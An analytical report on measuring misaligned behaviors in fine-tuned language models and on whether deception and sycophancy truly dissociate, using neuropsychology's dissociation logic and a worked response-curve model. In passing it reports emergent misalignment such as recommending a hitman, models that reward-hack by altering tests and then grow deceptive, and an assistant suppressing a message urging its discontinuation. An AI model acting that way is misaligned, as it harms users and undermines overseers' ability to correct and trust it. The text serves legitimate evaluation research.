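# Evaluation Artifacts That Mimic Dissociations Between Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models

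## Misaligned behaviors, how they are scored, and what it means for two to come apart

A misaligned behavior of a language model is a kind of output that goes against what its developers and users intend, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy), or giving dangerous instructions. Researchers often measure several such behaviors in one model before and after changing it, and sometimes they report a dissociation, in which the behaviors don't change together. For example, deception might rise while sycophancy stays the same. Sometimes this happens because the two behaviors have separate causes inside the model, as many readers assume. But a single underlying tendency can produce the same pattern if the test for one behavior is more sensitive to it than the test for the other.

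A disposition, in this report, is something in the model that makes one or more behaviors more likely, and it can be stronger or weaker. Researchers infer dispositions from the rates they observe, such as the share of answers that contain a lie. This inference needs care even for a single behavior, because a model that has lost some of its knowledge will state more falsehoods without being more disposed to mislead.

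### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Most claims that one misaligned behavior can occur without another are based on fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning means further training a model that already works, usually on a small, specialized set of examples, to adjust the numerical weights that determine its output. Companies routinely do this to fit a general model to a particular job.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every reply consisted only of code with a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. More surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It recommended that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs,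 and it suggested a hitman to a user fed up with her husband. On a selected set of such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When the later GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned instead, the figure was about 50%.

Emergent misalignment is misaligned behavior that appears on unrelated prompts after a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that this must be a real change in behavior, not a by-product of the model having become less capable.

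The insecure code alone does not account for the effect. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure examples but had the user ask for the vulnerabilities, for example for teaching, and those models did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers hypothesize that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. An assistant looks malicious if it slips a vulnerability into a user's program, but helpful if the user asked for one.

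### The standard scoring procedure

Most later studies have kept the measuring procedure that the same group introduced. It begins with eight open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. The researchers sample many answers to each question, at a setting that lets the answers vary. When they followed models through training, they sampled 1,000 answers per question.

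An LLM judge then scores the answers. This is a second language model (GPT-4o in the original work) that rates another model's responses against a rubric. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100:

- Alignment, where 0 means an answer wholly at odds with human values and 100 an answer wholly in line with them.
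- Coherence, where 0 means gibberish, 50 a rambling answer that more or less makes sense, and 100 a clear one.

The researchers calculate each score by averaging every possible number the judge could give, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to it. This gives a finer-grained score than sampling one number. They then discard answers with coherence scores below 50 and count a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate is the share of remaining answers that count as misaligned.

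An answer with alignment 12 and coherence 90 counts as misaligned, while one with alignment 12 and coherence 40 is excluded from the count. An answer with alignment 35 and coherence 90 is counted as normal, although most people would probably find it unpleasant. The cut-off discards information by turning a graded score into a yes or no. If fine-tuning lowered the alignment score of every answer from 90 to 40, the reported rate of misalignment would still be zero.

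Rates from different papers also aren't directly comparable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a stricter judge and 44 questions instead of eight, so a 20% rate in their work does not mean the same thing as a 20% rate in the original.

A single rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, that scores eight behaviors separately, each with its own rubric and roughly 400 test items. They report every change as a headroom-normalized shift, the rise in a behavior's rate divided by the largest possible rise, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst attainable result. They fine-tuned 8 models on each of 13 datasets, and among the resulting 104 models, 1,317 pairs had identical rates on the original eight questions. Within such a pair, the largest difference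 on any one behavior was typically 0.28, about four times what resampling the test items would produce by chance. Researchers who score behaviors separately will therefore find many that seem to dissociate.

### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, one behavior changes and another changes much less or not at all. One example from EMERGE is Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. Averaged over the 13 datasets, fine-tuning shifted its deception score by 0.425 and its sycophancy score by 0.011. Fine-tuning appears to have made the model considerably more deceptive with almost no effect on its sycophancy.

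A double dissociation requires two cases that show opposite single dissociations. Betley and colleagues describe one when they compare their insecure-code models with jailbreak-tuned models, which were trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refuse explicit requests for harmful help, but give misaligned answers to innocent questions. The jailbreak-tuned models comply with harmful requests but do not show this broad misalignment. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon from jailbreaking, rather than a milder or stronger version of it.

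Authors differ on what counts as a double dissociation. Some compare the two behaviors within each model, so the first model must show more of behavior A than of B, and the second more of B than of A. Others compare the two models on each behavior, so the first model must show more of A and less of B than the second. Suppose the first model deceives 60% of the time and flatters 10% of the time, while the second deceives 40% and flatters 30%. This is a double dissociation under the comparison between models, but not under the comparison within models, because both deceive more than they flatter. Readers should check which comparison a paper uses.

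The term "dissociation" comes from the study of the human mind. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) cites the cognitive-science view that a double dissociation is the best available evidence that two processes are distinct. The paper examines whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions are one thing or two. They looked more unified inside Gemma-3-12B-IT and more distinct inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cognitive scientists trust single dissociations less, partly because of the resource artifact, in which one task needs more of a shared capacity than the other, so performance on the two can differ even without separate mechanisms.

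### What hangs on a dissociation

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment predicts that misaligned behaviors will mostly rise together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains it in full. A model first trains on large amounts of text, which teaches it to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects one of these, the helpful assistant, and refines it. Each new training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely to be malicious than a random programmer, so training on such code shifts the simulated character toward malice. A malicious character misbehaves in many settings.

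Evidence from inside the models supports this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. Comparisons between models provide further evidence. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, scored 24 models on 37 behaviors and found that one statistical component accounted for 60.2%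 of the variation, though they note that developers could produce the same result by applying similar training against every behavior.

Other findings from Wang and colleagues, however, look more like evidence of several dispositions than of one. Different training sets led to different kinds of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and notably less likely to give wrong answers, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make harmful recommendations. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature tied to sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

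Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, and found that after fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such trend. If they are right, a fine-tuned model may show one misaligned behavior but not another simply because the test prompts for the first resemble the training data more closely.

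A real dissociation would count heavily against the version of the persona explanation in which one feature drives all the misaligned behaviors. A looser version, in which training strengthens a mixture of characters, is compatible with many dissociations, since a sarcastic villain, for example, has no particular reason to flatter anyone. But unless its supporters say in advance which behaviors go with which character, no dissociation could count against it.

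If misaligned behaviors come from one disposition, a developer can test for a few of them and infer something about the rest, and training against one may reduce others. If they do not, a good result on sycophancy tests is no evidence that a model is not deceptive, and each behavior needs its own tests and probably its own remedy.

One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell these situations apart from rates alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, such as altering the tests meant to check the code. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet it became more deceptive: it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. Judged by these scores alone, this is a single dissociation between deception and broad misalignment. But the toxic persona feature was also more active in this model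 than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat, so the shared disposition may have grown, but not enough to show on the main test. In a separate experiment, the feature became more active when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose later, as the share of bad data grew. However, artificially strengthening the toxic persona did not increase this kind of deception, which is some evidence against a shared disposition.

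Four properties of the measurements can make one disposition look like two. Behaviors differ in base rate, the rate before any training or intervention, so the same increase in a disposition can add many percentage points to one and few to another. Floor and ceiling effects hide change in any behavior whose measured rate is already near its minimum or maximum. Judges are unreliable in general and may also detect one behavior better than another, so an equal rise in both may show up mainly in the one they detect better. Finally, some prompts bring out a behavior only when the disposition is strong, so the measured rate of a behavior tested with those prompts can stay flat while the rate of one tested with easier prompts rises.

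For any claimed dissociation, we should therefore ask whether one change in a single disposition could have produced both numbers, given how each behavior was measured.

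## Why neuropsychologists distrust single dissociations

Since the 1950s, neuropsychologists have argued about how to tell two mechanisms from one mechanism measured in two ways. They study people with brain injuries, who often lose one ability and keep another. A fine-tuned language model usually gains a misaligned behavior instead of losing an ability, but researchers in both fields infer separate mechanisms when one behavior changes and another doesn't, and they can make the same mistakes.

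### From selective impairment to separate mechanisms

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) begins its account with a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder for patients to tell things apart by sight. Even if they can still do so by touch, Teuber considered it premature to conclude that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with sight more vulnerable to damage there.

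Karl Lashley had already reported such a pattern in rats in 1930. He found that destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any part, seriously disturbed a rat's habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived damage of up to 50%. A researcher who saw only rats with 30% damage might have inferred that the brain has a separate mechanism for complex mazes.

Teuber asked for a double dissociation, in which patients with damage in one place have poor sight and intact touch, and patients with damage somewhere else have the reverse. If sight were easier to damage than touch, that could explain the first group but not the second. Teuber thought a double dissociation was conclusive proof of specialization. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that it was logically insufficient for that inference, though he later defended it as a pragmatic argument that was still valuable.

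Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged in the 1960s, dropped the requirement that the two injuries be in different places, because its practitioners want to identify the components of the mind, wherever in the brain they are. Two of its best-known patients together show a double dissociation of memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could repeat six digits forward and five backward. KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits, but his long-term learning was normal.

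HM's case alone would not have changed anyone's theory. Most psychologists then believed that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and more. A patient who lost only what long-term memory additionally needs would look like HM. KF was surprising because someone with such a poor short-term memory should not have been able to form normal long-term memories. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Tim Shallice about KF, he said that such a patient was theoretically impossible.

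### The resource artifact

Shallice later gave Teuber's worry its standard form in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. He imagined a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so nobody would propose a separate brain system for each kind. Shallice called this kind of dissociation a resource artifact. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991), his summary of the book, gives differences in resources among tasks as an example of the artifacts that can mislead researchers who study single patients.

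The idea assumes that damage to a mental component reduces the amount of some resource, and that performance on a task never improves as the resource shrinks. A performance/resource curve plots performance on a task against the amount of resource left. Two tasks that use the same component can have curves with quite different slopes and shapes. A resource artifact is a pattern of scores that this difference alone can explain. The corresponding plot for language models is the response curve, which plots the rate of a misaligned behavior against the strength of a disposition.

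Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, illustrate the artifact with running and walking. Many people who walk normally can hardly run. Both activities use the same legs, heart and lungs, but running demands more of them, so someone with limited stamina or air intake loses the ability to run first. Being able to walk but not run is therefore not evidence of separate walking and running systems.

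Gemma-4-31B's large shift in deception and tiny shift in sycophancy could have arisen in the same way. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a single disposition enough to produce a lot of deception but not much sycophancy. Separate causes could explain the two shifts equally well, so the shifts do not help us decide whether the behaviors share a cause.

Chater and Ganis claim that a resource artifact can produce a single dissociation but never a double one. Some people can walk but not run, while presumably nobody can run but not walk. Running depends more heavily on the system the two share, so damage severe enough to affect walking must affect running even more. Running and throwing, by contrast, dissociate in both directions. A broken leg stops a person from running but not from throwing, and a broken arm does the opposite.

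### One capacity, opposite profiles

The argument about running and walking assumes that running is harder than walking at every level of fitness. But the performance/resource curves of two tasks can cross, and then the task that is more impaired by mild damage is less impaired by severe damage.

Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, work through an example with three hypothetical tasks that all draw on one capacity, such as attention or working memory:

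- Performance on Task A falls in proportion to the capacity lost.
- Performance on Task B stays near its maximum until a patient has lost a great deal of capacity, and then drops sharply. This is common for well-practiced tasks.
- Performance on Task C follows an S-shaped curve. Losing up to 30% of capacity has almost no effect, but performance then falls faster than on Task A.

Suppose one patient has 75% of the capacity left and another has 30%. The scores below are illustrative, chosen to fit the shapes of the curves.

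| | Patient with 75% of capacity | Patient with 30% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 75 | 30 |
| Task B | 98 | 98 |
| Task C | 98 | 10 |

Both patients do equally well on Task B, which might suggest that neither has lost anything relevant to it. The patient with 75% of capacity does better on Task C than on Task A, and the reverse is true for the patient with 30%. The patients differ only in how much of one capacity they have left, but their results look like a double dissociation.

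A large gap between scores does not rule out a shared capacity either. The more severely injured patient shows a single dissociation, scoring 98 on Task B and 10 on Task C, yet the same capacity underlies both scores.

Bates and colleagues seem to contradict Chater and Ganis because they define a double dissociation differently. Bates and colleagues compare the tasks within each patient, while Chater and Ganis compare the patients on each task. By Chater and Ganis's definition, the patients in the table do not form a double dissociation, because the one with more capacity left does better on A and C and equally well on B.

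Shallice had drawn this distinction in 1988, and Davies labels the two patterns DD1 (within patients) and DD2 (between patients). One resource cannot produce DD2. Let *f*(*r*) and *g*(*r*) be the scores on two tasks for a patient with an amount *r* of the resource. The two curves can have any shape, as long as neither score ever falls as *r* rises. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on the first task, then *f*(*r*₁) > *f*(*r*₂), so patient 1 must have more of the resource. If patient 2 beats patient 1 on the second task, then *g*(*r*₂) > *g*(*r*₁), so patient 2 must have more, which contradicts the first result.

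Two language models can differ in which behavior they show most and still share a single underlying disposition. Suppose one model deceives 20% of the time and flatters 10% of the time, while another deceives 60% and flatters 80%. The second model shows more of both behaviors, so it may just have a stronger form of the same disposition. In the earlier pair, one model deceives 60% of the time and flatters 10%, while the other deceives 40% and flatters 30%. The first deceives more and the second flatters more, so no single disposition can produce those rates if strengthening it never reduces either behavior.

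Betley and colleagues' comparison of insecure-code models with jailbreak-tuned models passes this test, because each kind of model showed more of one misaligned behavior than the other did. Their claim that the two kinds of training have different effects is therefore better supported than any claim based on one model's uneven scores.

### Ruling out chance

All of this assumes that the scores are exact. Real scores contain error, and two patients with identical injuries will rarely get identical results.

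Researchers who studied single patients traditionally diagnosed a "classical dissociation" when the patient was impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other. A researcher might set the limit at two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the average of healthy people. A patient who scores 2.1 standard deviations below average on one task and 1.9 below on the other then has a dissociation, although the two scores are almost the same.

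Such mistakes can be common. If a patient's true ability on both tasks lies exactly at the limit, measurement error is as likely to push each score above the limit as below it. If the errors are independent, the scores will fall on opposite sides of the limit half the time, and the researcher will report a dissociation in a patient whose deficits are equal.

Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, examined a further criterion. The researcher converts both of the patient's scores to a common scale and checks whether the difference between them is extreme compared with the same difference in healthy controls. The threshold for an extreme difference depends partly on how strongly the two tasks correlate, because people rarely score very differently on strongly correlated tasks.

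They tested the criteria on simulated cases whose true condition they knew and counted the false alarms. The conventional criteria often found dissociations in healthy controls, and very often in patients with equal deficits on both tasks. With the added criterion, error rates were low for controls and acceptable for patients, even when control scores were not normally distributed. In further simulations, Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria for a classical dissociation had false-alarm rates of 1.3% to 6.7%, compared with 20.7% to 49.3% for a competing method from Mycroft, Mitchell and Kay.

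Crawford and Garthwaite's *Detecting dissociations in single-case studies* also examined strong dissociations, in which a patient does badly on both tasks but much worse on one. Two methods for detecting these rarely misclassified healthy people. That is only modestly reassuring, because researchers usually look for dissociations in patients who have already lost some ability. It would be more useful to know how often a method misclassifies a patient who is equally impaired on both tasks.

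Strict criteria also miss real dissociations. McIntosh describes comparisons between a single patient and a control group as inherently low-powered, meaning they often miss real differences. In *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*, he proposes testing only the difference between the tasks, without requiring that the patient be clearly impaired on either one. In his simulations, this approach detected more of the true dissociations.

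Researchers can sample thousands of answers from a language model, while a clinician may get only an hour with a patient. But few of these researchers have anything like the control groups that neuropsychologists use. Here, a control group would be a set of models fine-tuned on harmless data, which would show how much two behaviors diverge without harmful training.

Even a proper control group may not be enough. Bates and colleagues point out that healthy people often score close to 100% on clinical tests, so their scores barely vary and give almost no information about how performance changes when capacity drops. Language models have the same problem at the other end of the scale, because a 0% rate of a behavior in an unmodified model doesn't show how quickly that rate would rise. Bates and colleagues recommend a large reference group of patients at risk for the deficits being studied. They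 used two such groups from a hospital in Rome, 204 patients tested for language problems and 146 for neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space). The 104 fine-tuned models in the EMERGE study could serve a similar purpose.

Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria address only chance. Someone with weak lungs who walks normally but cannot run has a real difference between the two abilities. That difference would meet the criteria every time and still be a resource artifact. A significant difference between two behaviors in one model could also be a resource artifact. When two models are compared, the rule about crossing scores applies only if both differences are larger than chance would produce. Davies notes that two classical dissociations do not guarantee this, because the two patients' scores on one of the tasks may fall just on either side of the limit.

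### What a double dissociation can establish

Suppose, then, that the scores cross between patients and that chance is not to blame. Neuropsychologists still disagree about what follows.

Davies argues that much of the disagreement rests on a misunderstanding of how neuropsychologists reason. Like Max Coltheart, on whose work he draws, he holds that they use inference to the best explanation, as other scientists do. They compare the available theories, ask which best explains all the evidence, and accept that a better one may come along. HM and KF together made the theory that long-term memory has its own route more credible than its rival, but did not prove it. Davies doubts that anyone relied on the special rule of logic that critics often attribute to neuropsychologists and then show to be invalid, which leads from double dissociations to separate mental modules.

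This is a reasonable defense, but it means the strength of any double dissociation depends on how good the other explanations are, and there are several. One involves two components that both tasks use. If reading abstract words depends more on the first component and reading concrete words depends more on the second, partial damage to the first will mainly affect abstract words, and partial damage to the second will mainly affect concrete ones. The patients' scores can cross even though neither component is specific to one task. Davies calls such cases complementary resource artifacts.

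David Plaut demonstrated this in an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meanings. For every word, one set of connections produced a rough first guess at the meaning, and another set refined it. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections that made the first guess, the network read abstract words very badly but concrete ones still relatively well. When he removed 70% of the refining connections, it read concrete words worse than abstract ones. The meanings of concrete words have more features, so the network had learned to settle on those meanings more firmly during refinement, and it relied more on that step to read concrete words.

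Chater and Ganis describe a more unsettling case, in which a double dissociation points toward components that do not exist. They damaged a simple computer memory circuit, built from a handful of logic gates, in every way they could. The circuit either copies a stream of incoming letters (repetition) or holds one letter and ignores the rest (rehearsal). Five kinds of damage abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and sixteen abolished both. The circuit has no separate modules for the two tasks. As far as it has larger parts at all, one controls what comes in and the other stores it, and both tasks need both parts. Yet anyone who saw only the results of the damage would probably draw a diagram with one module for repetition and another for rehearsal.

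In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater makes the same point with everyday examples. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, while another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both foods are still digested by one system, with small chemical differences somewhere along the way, so the allergies are not evidence of separate digestive systems. Chater also describes how a backup strategy can create a double dissociation. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write on a blackboard with it. Someone with injured legs can write on the blackboard from a chair but cannot pick fruit from one. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and they differ only in which of these a person can do without.

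These examples weaken the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules, but they do not support the idea that a single quantity explains everything. Plaut damaged two different sets of connections, and the people with allergies react to two different substances. Chater and Ganis note that the method of double dissociation assumes one number can measure how well each module is working, and their circuit can fail in many ways that no single number captures. Neuropsychologists who hope to map the mind have good reason to be disappointed. Whether a single graded disposition explains two misaligned behaviors is a narrower question, and scores that cross between models can be enough to answer it, even if they don't show how many causes there are or what those causes are.

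The answer assumes that neither curve ever slopes downward. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, warn that a single process can mimic a double dissociation as well as a single one. They propose testing instead for any relation between two tasks that does not run consistently in one direction. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that under the older method, scores that cross are enough to reject a single process if performance on both tasks rises with that process, but not if performance might rise on one task and fall on the other.

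Davies describes a simulation that shows how the assumption can fail. Christopher Kello and colleagues trained a network until it got every item right, then produced a double dissociation by varying one setting between low and high values. The setting controls how strongly the network's internal units respond to their input. Raising it did not always improve performance, so a single quantity could produce a pattern that a resource never could.

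Dispositions in language models might work like this too. A model with a mild tendency to deceive might comply with some dangerous requests, while one with a stronger tendency might refuse them because refusing makes it look safe. Compliance would then fall as the disposition grew, and two models could show crossing scores even though they differed only in the strength of one disposition. Researchers who rely on crossing scores should at least check that both behaviors increase as models receive more of the same training.

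The models might also differ along a continuum. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees well at 9 degrees from the center but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. This is a double dissociation, but nobody thinks the brain has one module for 9 degrees and another for 15. If Li and colleagues are right that fine-tuned models misbehave most on prompts close to their training data, two models trained on different data could produce a double dissociation too. That would still be evidence against a single disposition, but poor evidence for separate deceptive and sycophantic dispositions.

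Fine-tuning also differs from brain injury in a way that weakens the analogy. Cognitive neuropsychologists assume that an injury can remove or impair parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. This assumption, which Coltheart calls subtractivity, lets researchers draw conclusions about healthy minds from damaged ones. Fine-tuning is not limited in this way, so when two fine-tuned models doubly dissociate, the training may have created the difference. The original model need not have contained two separate dispositions that training then strengthened.

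Chater has doubts about double dissociations, but he argues that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. For example, some patients can read familiar words but struggle to read made-up ones aloud, and certain neural network models of reading have had trouble reproducing this pattern. On this view, researchers can judge a single dissociation between deception and sycophancy by working out which combinations of rates one disposition could produce, then checking whether the observed rates are among them.

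## A worked model of one disposition that looks like two

The rival explanation for any claimed dissociation is that training strengthened a single disposition, and one behavior requires more of it than the other. Stated loosely, this hypothesis can fit almost any result. Writing it as an equation makes it precise enough to falsify.

### The response curve

Let *t* be the strength of a model's disposition. The probability *p* that a prompt brings out a particular behavior is

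*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *d*)))

where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) to the power *x*. Plotted against *t*, this is an S-shaped response curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

- *t* is the same for every behavior, and training can raise or lower it. Its scale has no natural zero, so a negative value has no special meaning.
- *d* is the prompt difficulty. When *t* equals *d*, the behavior appears half the time.
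- *a* is the steepness of the curve. If *a* is small, the rate rises gradually as *t* increases. If *a* is large, the behavior switches on almost at once when *t* passes *d*.

Rearranging the equation shows that the log-odds of the behavior, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), equal *a*(*t* − *d*). Raising *t* by 1 therefore raises the log-odds by *a*, whatever the starting rate. The change in percentage points does depend on the starting rate, because the slope of the curve, *a* × *p*(1 − *p*), is greatest at 50% and almost zero near 0% and 100%.

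The equation comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks, treating models as test-takers, prompts as questions and safe responses as correct answers. To describe misaligned behavior, we have to reverse that scale. A prompt that few models answer safely then has a low *d*, because even a weak disposition can bring out the behavior.

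### One rise, two very different results

Suppose a deception test has a difficulty of 1 and a sycophancy test has a difficulty of 5, both with a steepness of 1. Fine-tuning raises *t* from −1 to 1.5.

| | Deception (*d* = 1) | Sycophancy (*d* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before fine-tuning | 12% | 0.2% |
| Rate after fine-tuning | 62% | 2.9% |
| Rise in percentage points | 50 | 2.7 |
| Rise in log-odds | 2.5 | 2.5 |

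By construction, one disposition produced both changes, and they are the same size in log-odds. But a researcher who drew 50 samples from the fine-tuned model would see no sycophancy about 23% of the time. With 50 samples before fine-tuning and 50 after, about one experiment in five would find no sycophancy either time. A researcher who got that result would naturally conclude that fine-tuning made the model deceptive but did not affect its sycophancy.

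A model that starts with a stronger disposition can show the opposite pattern. If *t* rises from 5 to 7, deception goes from 98% to nearly 100%, while sycophancy goes from 50% to 88%. Two experiments on different starting models could therefore report opposite single dissociations even though one disposition explains both. The rule that one disposition cannot produce crossing scores still holds, because it applies to the rates themselves, not to changes in them.

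Real experiments run into rates this low. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (*Propensity Inference*, 2026) studied unsanctioned behavior, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. Their first tests typically found no cases, so they modified the tests until some appeared, which amounts to lowering *d* in the equation. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (*Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, 2026) point out that a behavior's underlying probability can change while the behavior is still too rare to show up in samples, so the measured rate looks constant.

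Something similar may explain a result from Domingues and colleagues. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18 on their own benchmark. Fine-tuning on one set of misaligned math examples also gave 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Perhaps a disposition has to be stronger to show up on the standard questions than on the benchmark's prompts, though separate causes would also fit these figures.

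Experimental psychologists have made the same mistake. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019) reexamines studies of reasoning and category learning in which researchers inferred separate processes because a manipulation affected one task more than another. That inference assumes a linear relationship between an underlying variable and test scores. Many of the dissociations disappeared when the analysis dropped that assumption.

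### Limits on the curve, and errors by the judge

Real response curves may not run all the way from 0 to 1. Adding a lower limit *c* and an upper limit *u* gives

*p* = *c* + (*u* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *d*)))

The lower limit is above zero if the behavior also happens for reasons unrelated to the disposition. A model with no disposition to deceive, for example, still makes false statements when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The upper limit is below one if something else prevents the behavior, for example when a model lacks the knowledge to give working instructions for a weapon.

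Limits on a behavior's rate also make the rise in its log-odds smaller. If sycophancy in the worked example had a lower limit of 5%, its rate would rise from 5.2% to 7.8%, which is a rise of 0.42 in log-odds instead of 2.5. An upper limit has the same effect. A behavior with a difficulty of −3 would rise from 88% to 99% without an upper limit, but with a limit of 90% it would rise from 79% to 89%, or 0.75 in log-odds.

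An LLM judge's mistakes have the same mathematical effect. If the judge detects a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of the innocent answers, then

measured rate = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*

If a behavior's true rate can range from 0 to 1, the judge's errors limit its measured rate to between *f* and *s*. The measured rates alone therefore cannot show whether the judge misses half the cases or the behavior never exceeds 50%. If the judge in the worked example missed half the sycophancy, the chance of finding none in 50 samples after fine-tuning would rise from 23% to 48%.

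Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether adding limits like these improved the fit to their data. A lower limit improved it on only one of the eight benchmarks, HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They suggest a lenient judge is the reason. Because they score safe responses, a lower limit in their analysis corresponds to an upper limit on misaligned behavior. Adding an upper limit as well helped on none of the benchmarks. That is weak evidence against such limits, since the larger equation had up to about 5,000 parameters to estimate from about 170 models, and the fitting procedure often failed.

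### Where each confound enters

| Confound | What differs in the equation | Effect on the measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The gap between *t* and *d* before training, or the lower limit *c* | The same rise in *t* adds more percentage points to one behavior than to another |
| Floor and ceiling effects | How close *p* is to *c* or *u* | Large changes in *t* barely show |
| Judge's detection | *s* and *f* | Every change shrinks by a factor of *s* − *f* |
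| Prompt difficulty | *d* | The behavior starts to appear at a higher or lower *t* |

The base rate depends partly on prompt difficulty, *d*, so a low base rate may only mean that the prompts are hard. But the base rate also depends on the model, while *d* is a property of the prompts alone, so researchers can change *d* for the same model by rewriting the prompts.

Differences in the steepness *a*, which none of the four confounds involves, can also make one disposition look like two. If the deception curve is twice as steep as the sycophancy curve, the same change in the disposition will raise deception twice as much in log-odds. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that steepness varied roughly tenfold among the prompts within each of eight benchmarks, and they rejected the assumption of equal steepness on all of them.

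Averaging over prompts also flattens a curve. If half the prompts for a behavior have a difficulty of 1 and half have a difficulty of 5, each with a steepness of 1, the average rate in the worked example rises from 6% to 33%. That is a rise of 2.0 in log-odds, although the rate on each prompt rose by 2.5. Log-odds are a better scale than percentage points for comparing behaviors, but unequal rises in log-odds still don't prove that the dispositions are separate.

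### How far the comparison with brain injury holds

The response curve corresponds to the curves that Bates and colleagues drew for patients who share one capacity. A disposition differs from a resource such as attention, though, because attention used on one task is unavailable for another, while a model that deceives in one answer is no less disposed to deceive in the next. A disposition also has no full amount and can move in either direction, whereas a patient can only fall short of full capacity.

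The argument about one disposition survives these differences. Its weak point is still the assumption that neither behavior becomes rarer as *t* rises.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that curves that only rise are unsuited to modeling propensities, their term for a model's behavioral tendencies. On a task that requires some risk, a model that is too risk-averse will do badly, and so will a reckless one. They multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one, so success is most likely within a band of values. The ordinary response curve is the special case in which the band has no upper edge.

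Their objection applies less strongly to misaligned behavior than to task success, which they model. Too much caution can cause failure at a task without making cautious choices less frequent. Similarly, the rate of deception can keep rising as the disposition gets stronger. The hill shape would matter if a test's scores peaked at a moderate level of the disposition, for example because it counted a lie only if a reader might believe it.

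A more serious problem is that training can change the curves as well as *t*. Fine-tuning a model on sycophantic answers teaches it sycophancy directly, which could lower *d* for sycophancy in the equation without changing *t*. To allow for this, Domingues and colleagues report emergent effects separately from any behavior that the training data target. Training can also raise *c* by damaging a model's knowledge. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift in their study, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so they warn that part of its shift may not be misalignment.

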